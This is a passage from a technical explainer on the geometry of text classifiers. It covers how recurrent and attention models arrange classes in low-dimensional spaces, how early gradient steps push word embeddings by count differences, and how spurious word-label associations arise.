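Here μ_1, μ_2 and so on are the variances along the principal components. Two equal variances give a ratio of 2, and variances of 3 and 1 give 16/10, or 1.6.

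The real text came from AG News and DBPedia, a collection of Wikipedia abstracts in 14 categories such as company, athlete and village. Networks trained on three classes from either collection formed approximate triangles, and networks trained on four classes formed approximate tetrahedra, with one exception described below. An LSTM trained on a four-class task had three slow modes, one for each dimension of the tetrahedron. The evidence for more than four unordered classes comes only from the artificial language.

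The shapes were less regular on real text. This could be because real classes overlap in vocabulary to different degrees, but the length of training may matter too. In *Structure Before Collapse*, Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained small transformers on three-word inputs that described a colored shape, with one label for each of the eight combinations of two colors and four shapes. After 30 passes through the data, inputs that shared a color or a shape had similar internal vectors even when their labels differed. After 10,000 passes, the largest model's vectors had moved toward a regular simplex, in which a red circle is as far from a red square as from a blue star. A text classifier whose training stops early could therefore still show similarities between classes that longer training would erase. Nobody has tested this on the recurrent networks.

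### Predicting the dimension from word counts

Latent semantic analysis is a method from the 1990s for finding patterns in a table of word counts. Aitken and colleagues applied it to tables like the one above, with a row for each word and a column for each class (or the reverse, which makes no difference). The method uses singular value decomposition, which writes a table as a sum of simple patterns:

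`entry[word, class] = Σ_k σ_k × u_k[word] × v_k[class]`

Each pattern k has one number for every word, one number for every class and an overall size σ_k, the singular value. The patterns are ordered from largest to smallest, and the first r give the best possible approximation of the table using r patterns. If two patterns reproduce nearly the whole table, the evidence vectors lie close to a plane. On raw counts, common words such as "the" would create a large pattern with nearly equal numbers for all classes. That pattern has little effect on the softmax output, so it makes sense to subtract each word's mean before predicting the dimension.

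Star ratings show how relations between classes can reduce the number of patterns. The counts in this table are invented:

| Word | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Sentiment | Intensity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| horrible | 52 | 28 | 12 | 4 | 4 | −12 | 4 |
| poor | 26 | 32 | 30 | 20 | 2 | −6 | −4 |
| okay | 4 | 28 | 36 | 28 | 4 | 0 | −8 |
| amazing | 4 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 52 | 12 | 4 |

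The two scores on the right determine all five counts, apart from the word's mean:

`counts = mean + sentiment × (−2, −1, 0, 1, 2) + intensity × (2, −1, −2, −1, 2)`

For "horrible", whose mean is 20, the first count is 20 + 24 + 8 = 52. Once the means are subtracted, a singular value decomposition of this table would produce exactly two patterns, whereas five unrelated classes would need four.

On the real star-rating data, two singular values explained more than 95 per cent of the variance, and the trained networks also used two dimensions. For the three news topics, the method again gave two dimensions, and it placed the three classes in the same arrangement as the network's readout vectors. The calculation requires no neural network, so it can estimate the dimension before training. It can't account for the penalty or the type of network, which also affect the dimension.

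More recent theory gives a reason for the agreement. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied models that predict the next word, where every word in the vocabulary is a class. They start from a table that records which words ever follow which contexts and subtract each context's average. The singular vectors of the resulting table approximately determine how the model arranges its vectors for words and contexts, and the model learns the largest patterns first. They compare this with latent semantic analysis. Their argument assumes that the model can give each context any vector, and it uses the presence or absence of a word, not its count. It therefore supports the general idea without proving that a GRU trained on reviews must use two dimensions.

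### Star ratings form a plane

When Aitken and colleagues trained a GRU to predict the five Yelp ratings, two principal components accounted for more than 98 per cent of the variance of its hidden states. The readout vectors fanned out across the plane of these components in order, from one star to five. They also found planes for three-class versions, which used only one-, three- and five-star reviews, and for Amazon product reviews. In their talk, they contrast this plane with the four-dimensional simplex that five unordered classes produce.

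The two directions correspond roughly to sentiment (good or bad) and intensity (strong or mild). "Horrible" pushed the hidden state in a different direction from "poor", so repeating "poor" did not have the same effect as writing "horrible" once. "Okay" counted as evidence for three stars. A network whose hidden state moved only along a line could not treat "okay" this way, because the word would have to push states at the two ends in opposite directions to bring them toward the middle.

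One dimension can be enough for a scale, since a program could add up a single sentiment score and divide its range into five intervals. *Ordinal Neural Collapse as a Representation Prior for Visual Navigation* (2026) reports a proof that the classes fall along a single line in ordinal regression, which also divides a range at cut-off points. A softmax classifier, however, computes a separate logit for each rating. If its hidden states lie on a line through the origin and it has no biases, each logit is the position on the line multiplied by a constant. The class with the largest constant has the highest logit on one side of the origin, and the class with the smallest constant has the highest logit on the other, so the classifier never predicts the other three.

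Aitken and colleagues saw a related effect in an artificial language whose only words were "good", "bad" and "neutral". They labelled phrases by dividing the range of total sentiment into equal intervals, and trained networks without biases. The hidden states lay in a plane, along a curve that bent around the origin. But the effect of each word varied strongly with the position of the hidden state, unlike in the networks trained on real reviews.

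They therefore built a second language in which each word has a sentiment score and an intensity score:

| Word | Sentiment | Intensity |
|---|---|---|
| awesome | 2 | 1 |
| good | 1 | −0.5 |
| okay | 0 | −2 |
| bad | −1 | −0.5 |
| awful | −2 | 1 |
| neutral | 0 | 0 |

A phrase gets three stars if its total intensity is negative and larger in magnitude than its total sentiment. Otherwise, the sign of the sentiment determines whether the rating is high or low, and the sign of the intensity determines whether it is extreme or moderate. "Awful" alone has a total sentiment of −2 and a total intensity of 1, so it gets one star. "Bad bad" has the same sentiment but an intensity of −1, so it gets two.

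Networks trained on this language closely resembled the ones trained on real reviews. I give this resemblance less weight than the word counts, which show the same two dimensions without having been designed to. Aitken and colleagues designed the second language after seeing what the networks trained on real reviews did.

### Labels that can occur together

In some tasks a text can have several labels or none. GoEmotions, for instance, contains 58,000 Reddit comments that people tagged with any of 27 emotions. A classifier for such a task makes a separate yes-or-no decision about each label, usually by turning each logit into its own probability:

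`probability of label i = 1 / (1 + e^(−logit_i))`

Adding 2 to every logit now raises every probability, so the total amount of evidence matters and the network needs all N dimensions for N labels.

Aitken and colleagues tested this with the labels "admiration" and "approval". They resampled the comments so that the four combinations (both labels, neither, only "admiration", only "approval") were equally common. The trained networks had two slow modes and used a plane, whereas two mutually exclusive classes would have needed only a line.

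An artificial version had a positive and a negative evidence word for each label. With two labels, the hidden states filled a square, and words for different labels pushed at right angles to each other, so evidence about one label did not change the other's score. With three labels, the hidden states filled a cube. Three yes-or-no decisions have eight possible outcomes, and a network that treated these as eight unrelated classes would need seven dimensions. The cube has only three because the outcomes are combinations of the same three decisions, and each label contributes one line attractor regardless of the other labels.

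The prediction failed on real comments with three labels. When Aitken and colleagues added "annoyance", the fixed points lay mostly in a plane with two slow modes, although the participation ratio was between 2 and 3. They suspect the cause is imbalanced data, since very few comments had more than one label. This fits the counting argument, because if every comment had exactly one label, the three labels would be exclusive in practice and need only two dimensions. Aitken and colleagues could have checked this by resampling the label combinations, as they did for two labels, but they don't report doing so.

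Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Label Imbalance Shapes Geometry*, developed a theory of networks with several labels per text. They measure how much information the label combinations provide about each contrast between classes. When two labels almost always occur together, for example, the data contain almost no information about how to tell them apart, and the theory no longer guarantees a stable arrangement. The theory covers a softmax-based training method, not separate yes-or-no decisions, and Ma and colleagues tested it only on artificial data. The theory makes the suspicion about GoEmotions plausible but doesn't confirm it.

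### A stronger penalty removes dimensions

The dimension depends on the strength of the L2 penalty as well as on the classes. Aitken and colleagues varied this penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the squared parameters. With a weak penalty, networks trained on Yelp spread into more than two dimensions and also used word order, although the first two dimensions still nearly separated the five ratings. As the penalty rose, accuracy usually declined gradually but dropped sharply a few times, first when the plane collapsed to a line. The network then kept one running total of sentiment, as in the two-class case, and different stretches of the line corresponded to different ratings.

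On four-class AG News, a strong penalty flattened the tetrahedron into a square. In a tetrahedron every class is equally far from the other three, but in a square each class has two neighbors and one opposite. The four topics can go around a square in three different orders. Aitken and colleagues trained ten networks of each of three types, 30 in all:

| Order around the square | Opposite pairs | Networks |
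|---|---|---|
| World, Sports, Sci/Tech, Business | Sports–Business, World–Sci/Tech | 26 |
| World, Sci/Tech, Business, Sports | Sports–Sci/Tech, World–Business | 4 |
| World, Sci/Tech, Sports, Business | World–Sports, Sci/Tech–Business | 0 |

If the order were random, each would appear about ten times. To explain the preference, Aitken and colleagues trained a bag-of-words model on the same stories and compared the weights of the 5,000 most common words. Words that favored Sports tended to count against Business, with a correlation of −0.81. The correlation between Sports and Sci/Tech was −0.61, and the other pairs had weaker negative correlations. Some negative correlation is unavoidable. If each word's four weights add up to zero and the classes are otherwise alike, every pair has a correlation of −1/3, which is much weaker than the correlation between Sports and Business.

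A short calculation shows why strongly opposed classes should end up at opposite corners. Put Sports at (1, 0), Business at (−1, 0), World at (0, 1) and Sci/Tech at (0, −1). A hidden state (x, y) then gives these logits:

```
Sports    x        World      y
Business −x        Sci/Tech  −y
```

The logits for Sports and Business always add up to zero, so the network can't record evidence that favors both over the other two topics. A word such as "sponsorship" might provide such evidence. The loss is smallest when few words favor both members of an opposite pair, which happens when the two classes' weights have a strong negative correlation. Sports and Business are therefore the best pair to place at opposite corners. This explanation fits the results well, but they come from a single dataset.

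Image classifiers show a similar tendency. Jiang, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes*, studied networks with more classes than a simplex could fit, where some classes must be closer together than others. Similar classes, such as cats and dogs, often got neighboring readout vectors, and forcing a different assignment made the networks worse.

Theory also suggests that a penalty should remove dimensions. *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias* (2024) shows that in deep networks the L2 penalty favors solutions with fewer dimensions, some of which have a lower total loss than the simplex. Simplexes may still be common in practice because a wide network can form them in more ways. The theory isn't about recurrent networks, so it is only a loose parallel.

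The update-gate recurrent network (UGRNN), a simpler relative of the GRU with a single gate, formed a square without the stronger penalty. It seemed to always learn a square on four-class AG News, while LSTMs and GRUs learned tetrahedra. Aitken and colleagues attribute this to the same correlations between classes. But the LSTMs and GRUs learned from the same stories, so the correlations can't fully explain the difference. Something about the UGRNN or its training must make it more likely to drop the third dimension.

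### Intent detection: seven classes in four or five dimensions

Two studies of voice-assistant and travel requests tested the N − 1 rule on more classes. *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo, 2024) used SNIPS, which has 14,484 voice-assistant requests spread almost evenly over seven classes, or intents. The same researchers' 2026 study extended the work to a much less balanced collection.

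Several of the earlier findings held. The hidden states occupied few dimensions, and the final states formed a separate cluster for each intent. The clusters were roughly the same distance from the starting state. Each readout vector pointed almost directly at the center of its own cluster, with an average cosine of about 0.95.

Seven classes should need six dimensions, but a GRU and a simple recurrent network with 20 hidden-state entries needed only four components to explain 95 per cent of the variance, and an LSTM needed five. The number varied with the type of network and with the sizes of the embedding and the hidden state. The networks with fewer dimensions were no less accurate. These networks also had the few separate stable points described earlier. Aitken and colleagues had seen a weaker form of this in their three-class news network, where the hidden state drifted most slowly near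 the corners of the triangle.

The 95 per cent threshold can't explain the gap. In a regular six-dimensional simplex with balanced classes, each dimension has a sixth of the variance, so five components would contain only 83 per cent. The hidden states had enough entries for six dimensions, and Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues used no L2 penalty on SNIPS. That leaves correlations between the intents as a possible cause, since some requests share much of their vocabulary. The obvious test would be latent semantic analysis of the word counts, which neither study ran.

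Fewer than six dimensions can be enough because a classifier only has to give the correct class the highest logit. If seven readout vectors were spaced evenly around a circle, each would give the highest logit in its own direction, even though all seven lie in a plane. The simplex has the widest margins between classes, but a network can classify correctly without it. The N − 1 rule is therefore better understood as the number of dimensions unrelated classes can use than as a minimum.

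The second collection, ATIS, has 5,871 requests for flight information in 26 intents, but 74 per cent of the requests belong to the intent "flight". Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues trained a GRU with 64 hidden-state entries and analyzed the 16 intents that occurred in both the training and the test data. Nine components reached 95 per cent of the variance, compared with the 15 that the rule gives for 16 classes. This figure is hard to interpret because rare intents contribute little to the variance. Only 6 of the 888 test requests analyzed were "meal" requests, for example, so the network could have a separate direction for "meal" that the threshold misses.

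The common intents formed clear clusters, while most rare ones merged into one dense region. On SNIPS, the researchers had used an algorithm to find the clusters automatically. It was unsuitable for the merged region, so they grouped the ATIS states by their true labels and took two measurements for each intent. The silhouette score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the final states of an intent are closer to each other than to those of the nearest other intent. The cosine shows how well the readout vector points at the center of the group. They compared both with the F1 score, a measure of accuracy for one class that is 1 at best and 0 at worst:

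| Intent | Training requests | Silhouette | Cosine | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| flight | 3,666 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| aircraft | 81 | −0.13 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| flight number | 12 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| meal | 6 | −0.21 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

"Meal" had neither a separate cluster nor a well-aimed readout vector, and the network never classified it correctly. "Aircraft" overlapped with other intents, but its readout vector was accurate enough for the network to classify most of the requests correctly. The words for "flight number" moved the hidden state to a distinct region, but the readout vector pointed elsewhere, and the network classified only two of the eight test requests correctly. With so few examples, the contrast between "aircraft" and "flight number" is suggestive at best, but it shows that a word can push the hidden state in a consistent direction even if the network hasn't learned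 which class that direction stands for.

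## Why does training give class-indicative words these embeddings?

Before training, the embeddings and readout vectors are random, so "football" is no better evidence for Sports than "the" is. Training moves each word's embedding toward the readout vectors of the classes where the word is more common than average, and away from those of the other classes. At first, the size of the move depends on how many more times the word occurs in one class than in another. Later it depends more on how reliably the word predicts the class. A word's meaning matters only to the extent that it affects which texts the word appears in.

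### The first training step

A simple classifier is enough to show why. It averages the embeddings of the T words in a text to get a vector h, and the logit of class i is r_i · h. *Word-Class Embeddings for Multiclass Text Classification* (Moreo, Esuli and Sebastiani, 2019) describes fastText, a text classification program, as a model that averages embeddings in this way.

The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. Gradient descent computes the derivative of the average loss with respect to each learned number. It then multiplies each derivative by a step size η, called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the corresponding number.

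For a single text, two derivatives are needed:

```
∂loss / ∂logit_i = p_i − y_i
∂logit_i / ∂E_s  = (k/T) r_i
```

Here E_s is the embedding of word s, and k is how many times s occurs in the text. The classifier gives class i the probability p_i, and y_i is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Multiplying the two derivatives and adding up over the classes gives the change that this text makes to the embedding:

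`η (k/T) Σ_i (y_i − p_i) r_i`

The factor y_i − p_i is positive only for the correct class, so the embedding moves toward that class's readout vector and away from the others.

If the embeddings start out small, all logits are close to zero and each p_i is about 1/N for N classes. Let there be n texts of length T, and let word s occur c_i times in class i and c times in total. The first step then changes its embedding by:

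`ΔE_s ≈ η/(nT) × Σ_i (c_i − c/N) r_i`

The term c/N is the average of the word's counts over the classes. The numbers in brackets are therefore the word's evidence vector with its mean subtracted, the same numbers that gave the dimension of the hidden states in the previous section. "Football" had +50 for Sports and −25 each for Business and World. With the three readout vectors from before, its embedding moves in this direction:

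```
50 × (0, 1) − 25 × (0.87, −0.5) − 25 × (−0.87, −0.5) = (0, 75)
```

The vector (0, 75) points in the same direction as the Sports readout vector. The same sum gives (60, −40.5) for "profits" and (17.4, 0) for "the". The dot products of (0, 75) with the readout vectors are 75, −37.5 and −37.5, which are 1.5 times the mean-subtracted counts. So after one training step, this classifier is roughly a bag-of-words model whose weights are the mean-subtracted counts, apart from a constant factor and what remains of the random starting values. This is one reason latent semantic analysis, which uses only the counts, can predict how a trained network arranges its classes.

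With two classes, the two brackets are (c₊ − c₋)/2 and minus that. If w is the difference between the readout vectors of the positive and the negative class, the formula becomes:

`ΔE_s ≈ η/(2nT) × (c₊ − c₋) w`

Training moves every word's embedding along the same line, in one direction if the word is more common in positive texts and in the other if it is more common in negative ones.

### The same step in a recurrent network

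In a recurrent network, a word reaches the logits only through the input Jacobian and, if more words follow, through the recurrent Jacobian. The chain rule therefore replaces r_i in the formula. For a word followed by k more words, the linear approximation gives:

`J_inpᵀ (J_recᵀ)^k r_i`

The symbol ᵀ means that the rows and columns of the matrix have changed places. The earlier toy network had an input Jacobian with the rows (0.6, 0.2) and (−0.5, −0.3) and a Sports readout vector of (1, −1). For the last word of a text, the new direction is:

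```
0.6 × 1 + (−0.5) × (−1) = 1.1
0.2 × 1 + (−0.3) × (−1) = 0.5
```

The embedding of "football" in that network was (2, 1), which points in almost the same direction as (1.1, 0.5). The embedding of "the" was (1, −2), which is almost at right angles to (1.1, 0.5). A gradient step from a sports text moves a word's embedding in the direction in which this Jacobian gives the largest increase in the Sports score. Embeddings and the input Jacobian fit together so well in trained networks because the Jacobian determines where the embeddings move, and training changes the matrices it is computed from at the same time.

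Because of the factor (J_recᵀ)^k, an untrained network also learns mostly from the last few words of each text. In a GRU whose gates start near one half, each further word cuts an earlier word's effect and its gradient by about half. The network has to develop its long memory before the early words in a review can influence training much.

### "Excellent", "the" and "sublime"

Suppose a collection of reviews contains 100,000 tokens, with equal amounts of positive and negative text. Three of its words have these (invented) counts:

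| Word | Positive uses | Negative uses | Difference | Signed frequency | Difference per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| excellent | 90 | 10 | 80 | 0.0008 | 0.80 |
| the | 3,010 | 2,990 | 20 | 0.0002 | 0.003 |
| sublime | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.00009 | 1.00 |

*Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced the signed frequency, α_s, which is the difference between the two counts divided by the total number of tokens. This frequency determines the first step, which is (η/2) α_s w.

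After this step, "excellent" has moved the furthest, as we would hope. But "the" has moved more than twice as far as "sublime", even though "the" barely indicates a review's class and "sublime" appears in only one class. This is because the step depends on the difference between a word's counts in the two classes, which can be larger for a very common word with a slight imbalance than for a rare word that appears in only one.

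A 200-token review contains about twelve uses of "the". Together these add 12 × 20 = 240 units to the logit, three times as much as a single "excellent". But positive and negative reviews contain "the" nearly equally often, so it mainly raises the positive score of every review by a similar amount.

### Why reliability matters later

The next steps correct this. Once the predictions have moved away from one half, the formula for two classes has to use the actual probabilities. If p is the average probability of "positive" that the classifier predicts over a word's uses, and p is about the same for its positive and negative uses, the push on the word is proportional to:

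`c₊ (1 − p) − c₋ p`

At p = 0.5, the push is 10 for "the", 40 for "excellent" and 4.5 for "sublime". Suppose that "the" has raised the average prediction to 0.51. The push on "the" is now 3,010 × 0.49 − 2,990 × 0.51 = −50, which is five times as strong as before and in the opposite direction. The pushes on "excellent" and "sublime" have hardly changed, at 39 and 4.4.

The push disappears when p equals c₊/c, the share of the word's uses that are in positive reviews. That share is about 0.502 for "the", 0.90 for "excellent" and 1 for "sublime". In an averaging classifier, an embedding stops moving when the average prediction over the word's uses matches this share, which is exact only if the texts have equal length. A very common word reaches this point after a small move, because its pushes are large and a small error reverses them. "Sublime" never reaches it, since no finite logit gives a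 probability of 1. Its embedding keeps moving, more and more slowly, until training ends or a penalty on the size of the parameters balances the push. Because "sublime" has only nine uses, its push is weak, and a modest penalty can limit how far its embedding moves.

This is why neutral words have little effect in trained networks even though they are the most frequent. It also means that a reliable but rare word can end up with too little influence.

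The optimizer also affects how far each word moves. Many networks are trained with Adam or its variant AdamW, which divide each number's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. On the first step, every number with a nonzero gradient therefore changes by about the same amount, so all three words would move equally far if the program used the whole collection at once. In practice it uses small random batches of texts. The difference for "the" is positive in some batches and negative in others, so its steps mostly cancel out, while "sublime" always moves the same way. Adam therefore gives common words less of an advantage than plain gradient descent does. *Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) reports a related effect in the output layer of language models, where more frequent tokens tend to have larger gradients early in training.

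### More general versions of the result

Yao, Hang and Xu (2026), in *Context Staircase*, studied a slightly more complex network, which adds up the embeddings of its inputs and applies a nonlinear function to the sum. They proved that the correct labels' contribution to the gradient of a word's embedding splits into a series of terms. The first depends only on how often each label occurs with the word, the second on the label together with one other word in the text, the third on the label and two other words, and so on. Every term is proportional to the word's overall frequency. Each additional word multiplies the term by another factor of the embeddings' size, so if the starting values are small, the first term is by far the largest at the start of training.

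Two tasks in their experiments show the limits of this first term. Both take two numbers as input. In the first, the label is their sum, and in the second, it is the remainder when the sum plus one is divided by a fixed number N. In ordinary addition, large numbers go with large sums, so different numbers occur with different labels at different rates. After brief training, the embeddings formed an ordered curve that closely matched these label frequencies. In the second task, every number occurs equally often with every label. The early embeddings all pointed in nearly the same direction, and the network learned nothing useful until terms involving both numbers became large enough. A text classifier would have the same difficulty if the classes differed only in how words were combined. When classifying topics or reviews, word counts are informative from the start, so this kind of network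 can use them to improve quickly before it learns anything about context.

A similar formula applies to language models, whose classes are the words of the vocabulary. Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, proved that early in training the output weights of a simplified transformer are close to a constant times:

`frequency of the pair − frequency of the first word / size of the vocabulary`

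This is again c_i − c/N, where c_i is the number of times word i follows the given word and N is the vocabulary size. The proof covers only a limited number of small training steps, but in experiments on natural text, the trained weights still matched the formula closely after that stage.

### Learning which words to attend to

The averaging classifier gives all the words in a text equal weight. Attention, the central mechanism of transformers, lets the weights vary. In Wu and colleagues' model, an extra classification token at the end of each text has its own embedding p, and the weight of the i-th word depends on the dot product of p with the word's embedding:

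```
weight_i = exp(p · E_i) / Σ_j exp(p · E_j)
logit    = Σ_i weight_i × (E_i · v)
```

The readout vector v is fixed and has length 1. In this model, an embedding's dot product with v determines which class the word supports, and its dot product with p determines how much attention the word gets.

Wu and colleagues start p and all the embeddings at random, with dot products close to zero. The attention weights are then nearly equal, and the model is almost the averaging classifier. Their Lemma 4.1 gives the result of the first gradient step for every word s in the vocabulary:

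`new E_s = old E_s + (η/2) α_s v + error`

The vector p changes only by an error term, so at this stage the model learns which class each word supports but not which words to attend to.

The lemma limits the length of the error to 11η/d^(1/4), where d is the number of entries in each embedding. With d = 2,048, as in the paper's experiments, the limit is about 1.6η. The move of "excellent" in the example above is 0.0004η, about 4,000 times smaller. The actual error may be much smaller than the limit, but the lemma guarantees a visible effect for such a word only if the embeddings have unrealistically many entries.

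In the second stage of the analysis, Wu and colleagues keep the word embeddings fixed and train only p, in steps so small that its path is continuous. This stage relies on a strong assumption about the data, that every text contains exactly one word that occurs only in positive texts or only in negative texts, and that all the other words have a signed frequency of exactly zero. The two texts "good film" (positive) and "bad film" (negative) satisfy this assumption.

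In this setting p grows without limit, which makes the attention weights more extreme because multiplying p by a constant multiplies all the differences between scores. Two words with scores of 2 and 1 have weights of 0.73 and 0.27, but with scores of 20 and 10 the first word has practically all the weight. By Theorem 4.3, if the direction of p converges, the word that predicts the label has the highest score in each text, and p separates the highest-scoring words from the others by the widest possible margin. An irrelevant word could still tie for the highest score. Wu and colleagues prove that the irrelevant words can't all tie, and that none of them do under an additional condition.

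The example shows how p finds both words. In "good film", more attention to "good" raises the probability of the correct label, so p moves toward the embedding of "good" and away from that of "film". In "bad film" it moves toward "bad" and away from "film". Adding the two gives this direction:

`E_good + E_bad − 2 E_film`

After the first step, "good" has a component along v and "bad" has an equal component in the opposite direction, so these components cancel. The remainder comes from the words' random starting values, which differ from word to word and are nearly orthogonal. The classification token therefore has to pick out the important words using the parts of the embeddings that identify individual words, since pointing only along v would favour positive words over negative ones.

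The theorem's conditions are far from practical. The learning rate of the first step must be at least 4n²T², which is 40 billion for a collection of 100,000 tokens. The embeddings must also be long enough to keep the errors small after such a step, which takes more than 10⁴⁴ numbers per embedding even for the two texts in the example. The theorem describes a mechanism that can operate, but experiments are needed to determine whether it does in ordinary models.

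### Attention and embeddings reinforce each other

An earlier study had already linked the growth of attention to the growth of embeddings. Lu, Mao and Nayak (2020), in *On the Dynamics of Training Attention Models*, gave each word two separate vectors, an embedding and a key. The key determines the word's attention score s, so the model can adjust the two functions independently. Each text contained one topic word, which indicated the class, and m other words. Starting from small random values, the length of the topic word's embedding (after a rescaling) follows its score:

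`length = √(2(s + (e^s − 1)/m))`

With twenty other words, the topic word's embedding has a length of about 1.5 at a score of 1 and about 2.8 at a score of 3. If the other words keep scores of zero, the topic word's share of the attention rises from 1/21, or about 5 per cent, to about 50 per cent at a score of 3. More attention gives the word a larger gradient, so its embedding grows faster, and a longer embedding raises the score. The formula holds for any classifier on top of the attention layer. For a fixed linear classifier, Lu and colleagues also proved that training ends with the attention on the topic word in every text.

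Lu and colleagues checked the formula on 800 artificial training texts with four topics and eight topic words. The measured lengths matched the prediction, and all three versions of the model classified every test text correctly. The proof assumes that topic words are much more frequent than other words. In the artificial texts, each topic word occurred about 100 times on average and each of the 5,000 other words about three times, but in real text the neutral words are the frequent ones. On sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the formula held at least early in training, but some words later deviated from it.

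*Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* (2021) found the same sequence in translation experiments. While the attention was still spread evenly, LSTMs with attention learned to translate individual words from how often words occurred together in paired sentences. This knowledge then guided what the attention learned.

### Tests on film and business reviews

Wu and colleagues tested their predictions on all the IMDB reviews and a similarly sized sample of Yelp reviews of similar length. They labeled one- and two-star reviews negative and four- and five-star reviews positive, and dropped three-star reviews. Unlike in the theory, they trained all parameters together until the loss stopped falling, using AdamW and 2,048-dimensional embeddings.

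For each token, they plotted the dot product of its embedding with v and with p. The dot product with v was high for tokens from mostly positive reviews and low for tokens from mostly negative ones. The dot product with p was highest for tokens strongly associated with either class. They saw the same patterns in artificial data with 964 irrelevant tokens and eight grades of relevant ones, which predicted the label between 55 and 98 per cent of the time.

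Wu and colleagues also trained a two-layer model. Its first layer mixes each word's embedding with those of the other words in the text, giving more weight to similar words, and its second layer works as before. Its final loss was around 0.00001, compared with around 0.1 for the one-layer model. With these losses, the models typically gave the correct label probabilities of 0.99999 and 0.90, respectively. The two-layer model must have used information that the simpler one could not, yet the plots of its embeddings looked very similar. Word-by-word evidence therefore remained in the embeddings even when the model could use combinations of words. They acknowledge that their theory covers only word frequencies and doesn't explain how a model learns relations between words.

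These experiments are weaker evidence about signed frequency than they seem. Before training, Wu and colleagues removed stop words (very common words such as "the"), reduced the remaining words to their stems, and deleted all tokens used fewer than 50 times. This preparation is common, but it would remove both "the" and "sublime" from the example above. Signed frequency and reliability differ most for words like these.

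The horizontal axis of the plots shows the difference between a word's two counts divided by its number of uses (the last column of the earlier table), rather than signed frequency. Wu and colleagues say they chose this measure because it gives clearer pictures for real data. "Sublime" scores 1.00 and "the" scores 0.003, the opposite of the order that the first step produces. The plots are good evidence that fully trained models encode how reliably a word predicts the label, as the stopping condition for the averaging classifier also suggests. They don't test whether the embeddings follow signed frequency early in training. Plotting the embeddings after a few steps of plain gradient descent, with the stop words and rare words left in, would test that.

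### Words and classes in one space by design

Some researchers have built this relationship between words and classes into their classifiers. In *Joint Embedding of Words and Labels for Text Classification*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2018) gave each class a vector in the same space as the word embeddings, as an "anchor point" for words of that class. The classifier's attention to a word depends on the cosines between the class vectors and the embeddings of the word and its neighbors. If a class has a descriptive name, such as "Computers & Internet", its vector can start from the ordinary embeddings of those words, so it has some meaning before training begins.

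Moreo and colleagues computed a vector for each word directly from the training texts, without any learning. The vector had one number per class, and they attached it to a standard pretrained embedding. Each number started as the share of the word's occurrences that were in texts of that class, usually with the occurrences weighted. They then standardized it so that a word with no particular link to the class got a value near zero. Because they used shares instead of differences in counts, "sublime" was stronger evidence than "the" from the beginning. Adding the vectors consistently improved topic classification on six datasets with four types of neural network. So networks can learn this information from the labels, but they don't always learn it as well as they could.

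### Association and meaning

The formula for the first step doesn't take into account what a word means, so a word that occurs mostly in positive reviews gets a positive push whether or not it expresses approval. Researchers call a word spurious if it predicts the label in the training data without being a reason for it. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (Wang and Culotta, 2020) gives the example of "Spielberg", which is more common in positive film reviews but is not itself praise.

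Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, illustrate the problem with a tiny made-up training set. Three positive reviews call the performances in a film excellent, exquisite and stunning, and one negative review calls the movie horrible. If we ignore the differences in length, the two-class formula gives "performances" a difference of 3, because it occurs three times in positive reviews and never in the negative one. "Excellent", "exquisite" and "stunning" occur once each, so their differences are 1. "Performances" expresses no sentiment but gets the largest push, because reviewers praise performances in many different ways. "Lackluster" isn't in the training set and gets no push, so a test review that reads "lackluster performances" scores +3 and the classifier calls it positive.

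More training does not necessarily solve this. A text that the classifier already gets right produces little further change, so later updates to a word depend on the other words in its texts. "Performances" can lose some of its weight if the data include negative reviews with that word. But if "performances" and "stunning" occurred equally often in the same texts, an averaging classifier would change both embeddings by the same amount at every step, and the labels would contain no information about which word mattered.

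To see what such associations do to a larger model, Chew and colleagues filtered a set of Amazon reviews, keeping those containing "book" only if they were positive and those containing "movie" only if they were negative. They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer, on the remaining reviews. Before fine-tuning, the words with the most similar vectors to "movie" included "film", "music" and "picture". Afterwards they included "flawed" and "disappointing". The neighbors of "book" changed from words such as "store" and "library" to words such as "perfect" and "remarkable". The fine-tuned model therefore represented "book" like a word of praise and "movie" like a word of complaint. These vectors come from the model's last layer when it reads a word alone, so they don't show that the input embeddings changed in the same way.

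The model classified 95.7 per cent of test reviews correctly when they had the same artificial association, but its accuracy was 53.3 per cent, little better than guessing, on reviews that contained "book" or "movie" without the association. A model trained on unaltered reviews got 95.6 per cent of them right. Penalizing changes to the pretrained parameters raised the first model's accuracy from 53.3 to 91.3 per cent. The pretrained model already had separate vectors for "movie" and "disappointing", and the penalty kept fine-tuning from merging them.

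An association this strong is unusual, but the neighbors also shifted when only 80 or 90 per cent of the reviews with each word followed the rule. Chew and colleagues also found natural examples. In the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, 92 per cent of the examples with "Spielberg" are positive, and fine-tuning moved the name from near similar-looking names to near words such as "exquisite" and "remarkable". In a collection of online comments labelled as toxic or harmless, fine-tuning moved "Canada" from near the names of other countries to near insults.

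Whether this counts as an error depends on where the classifier will be used. If future reviews come from the same source, "Spielberg" remains useful evidence, and ignoring it would make the predictions slightly worse. The association becomes harmful when the texts change, or when a mistake about a particular group of texts is especially serious.

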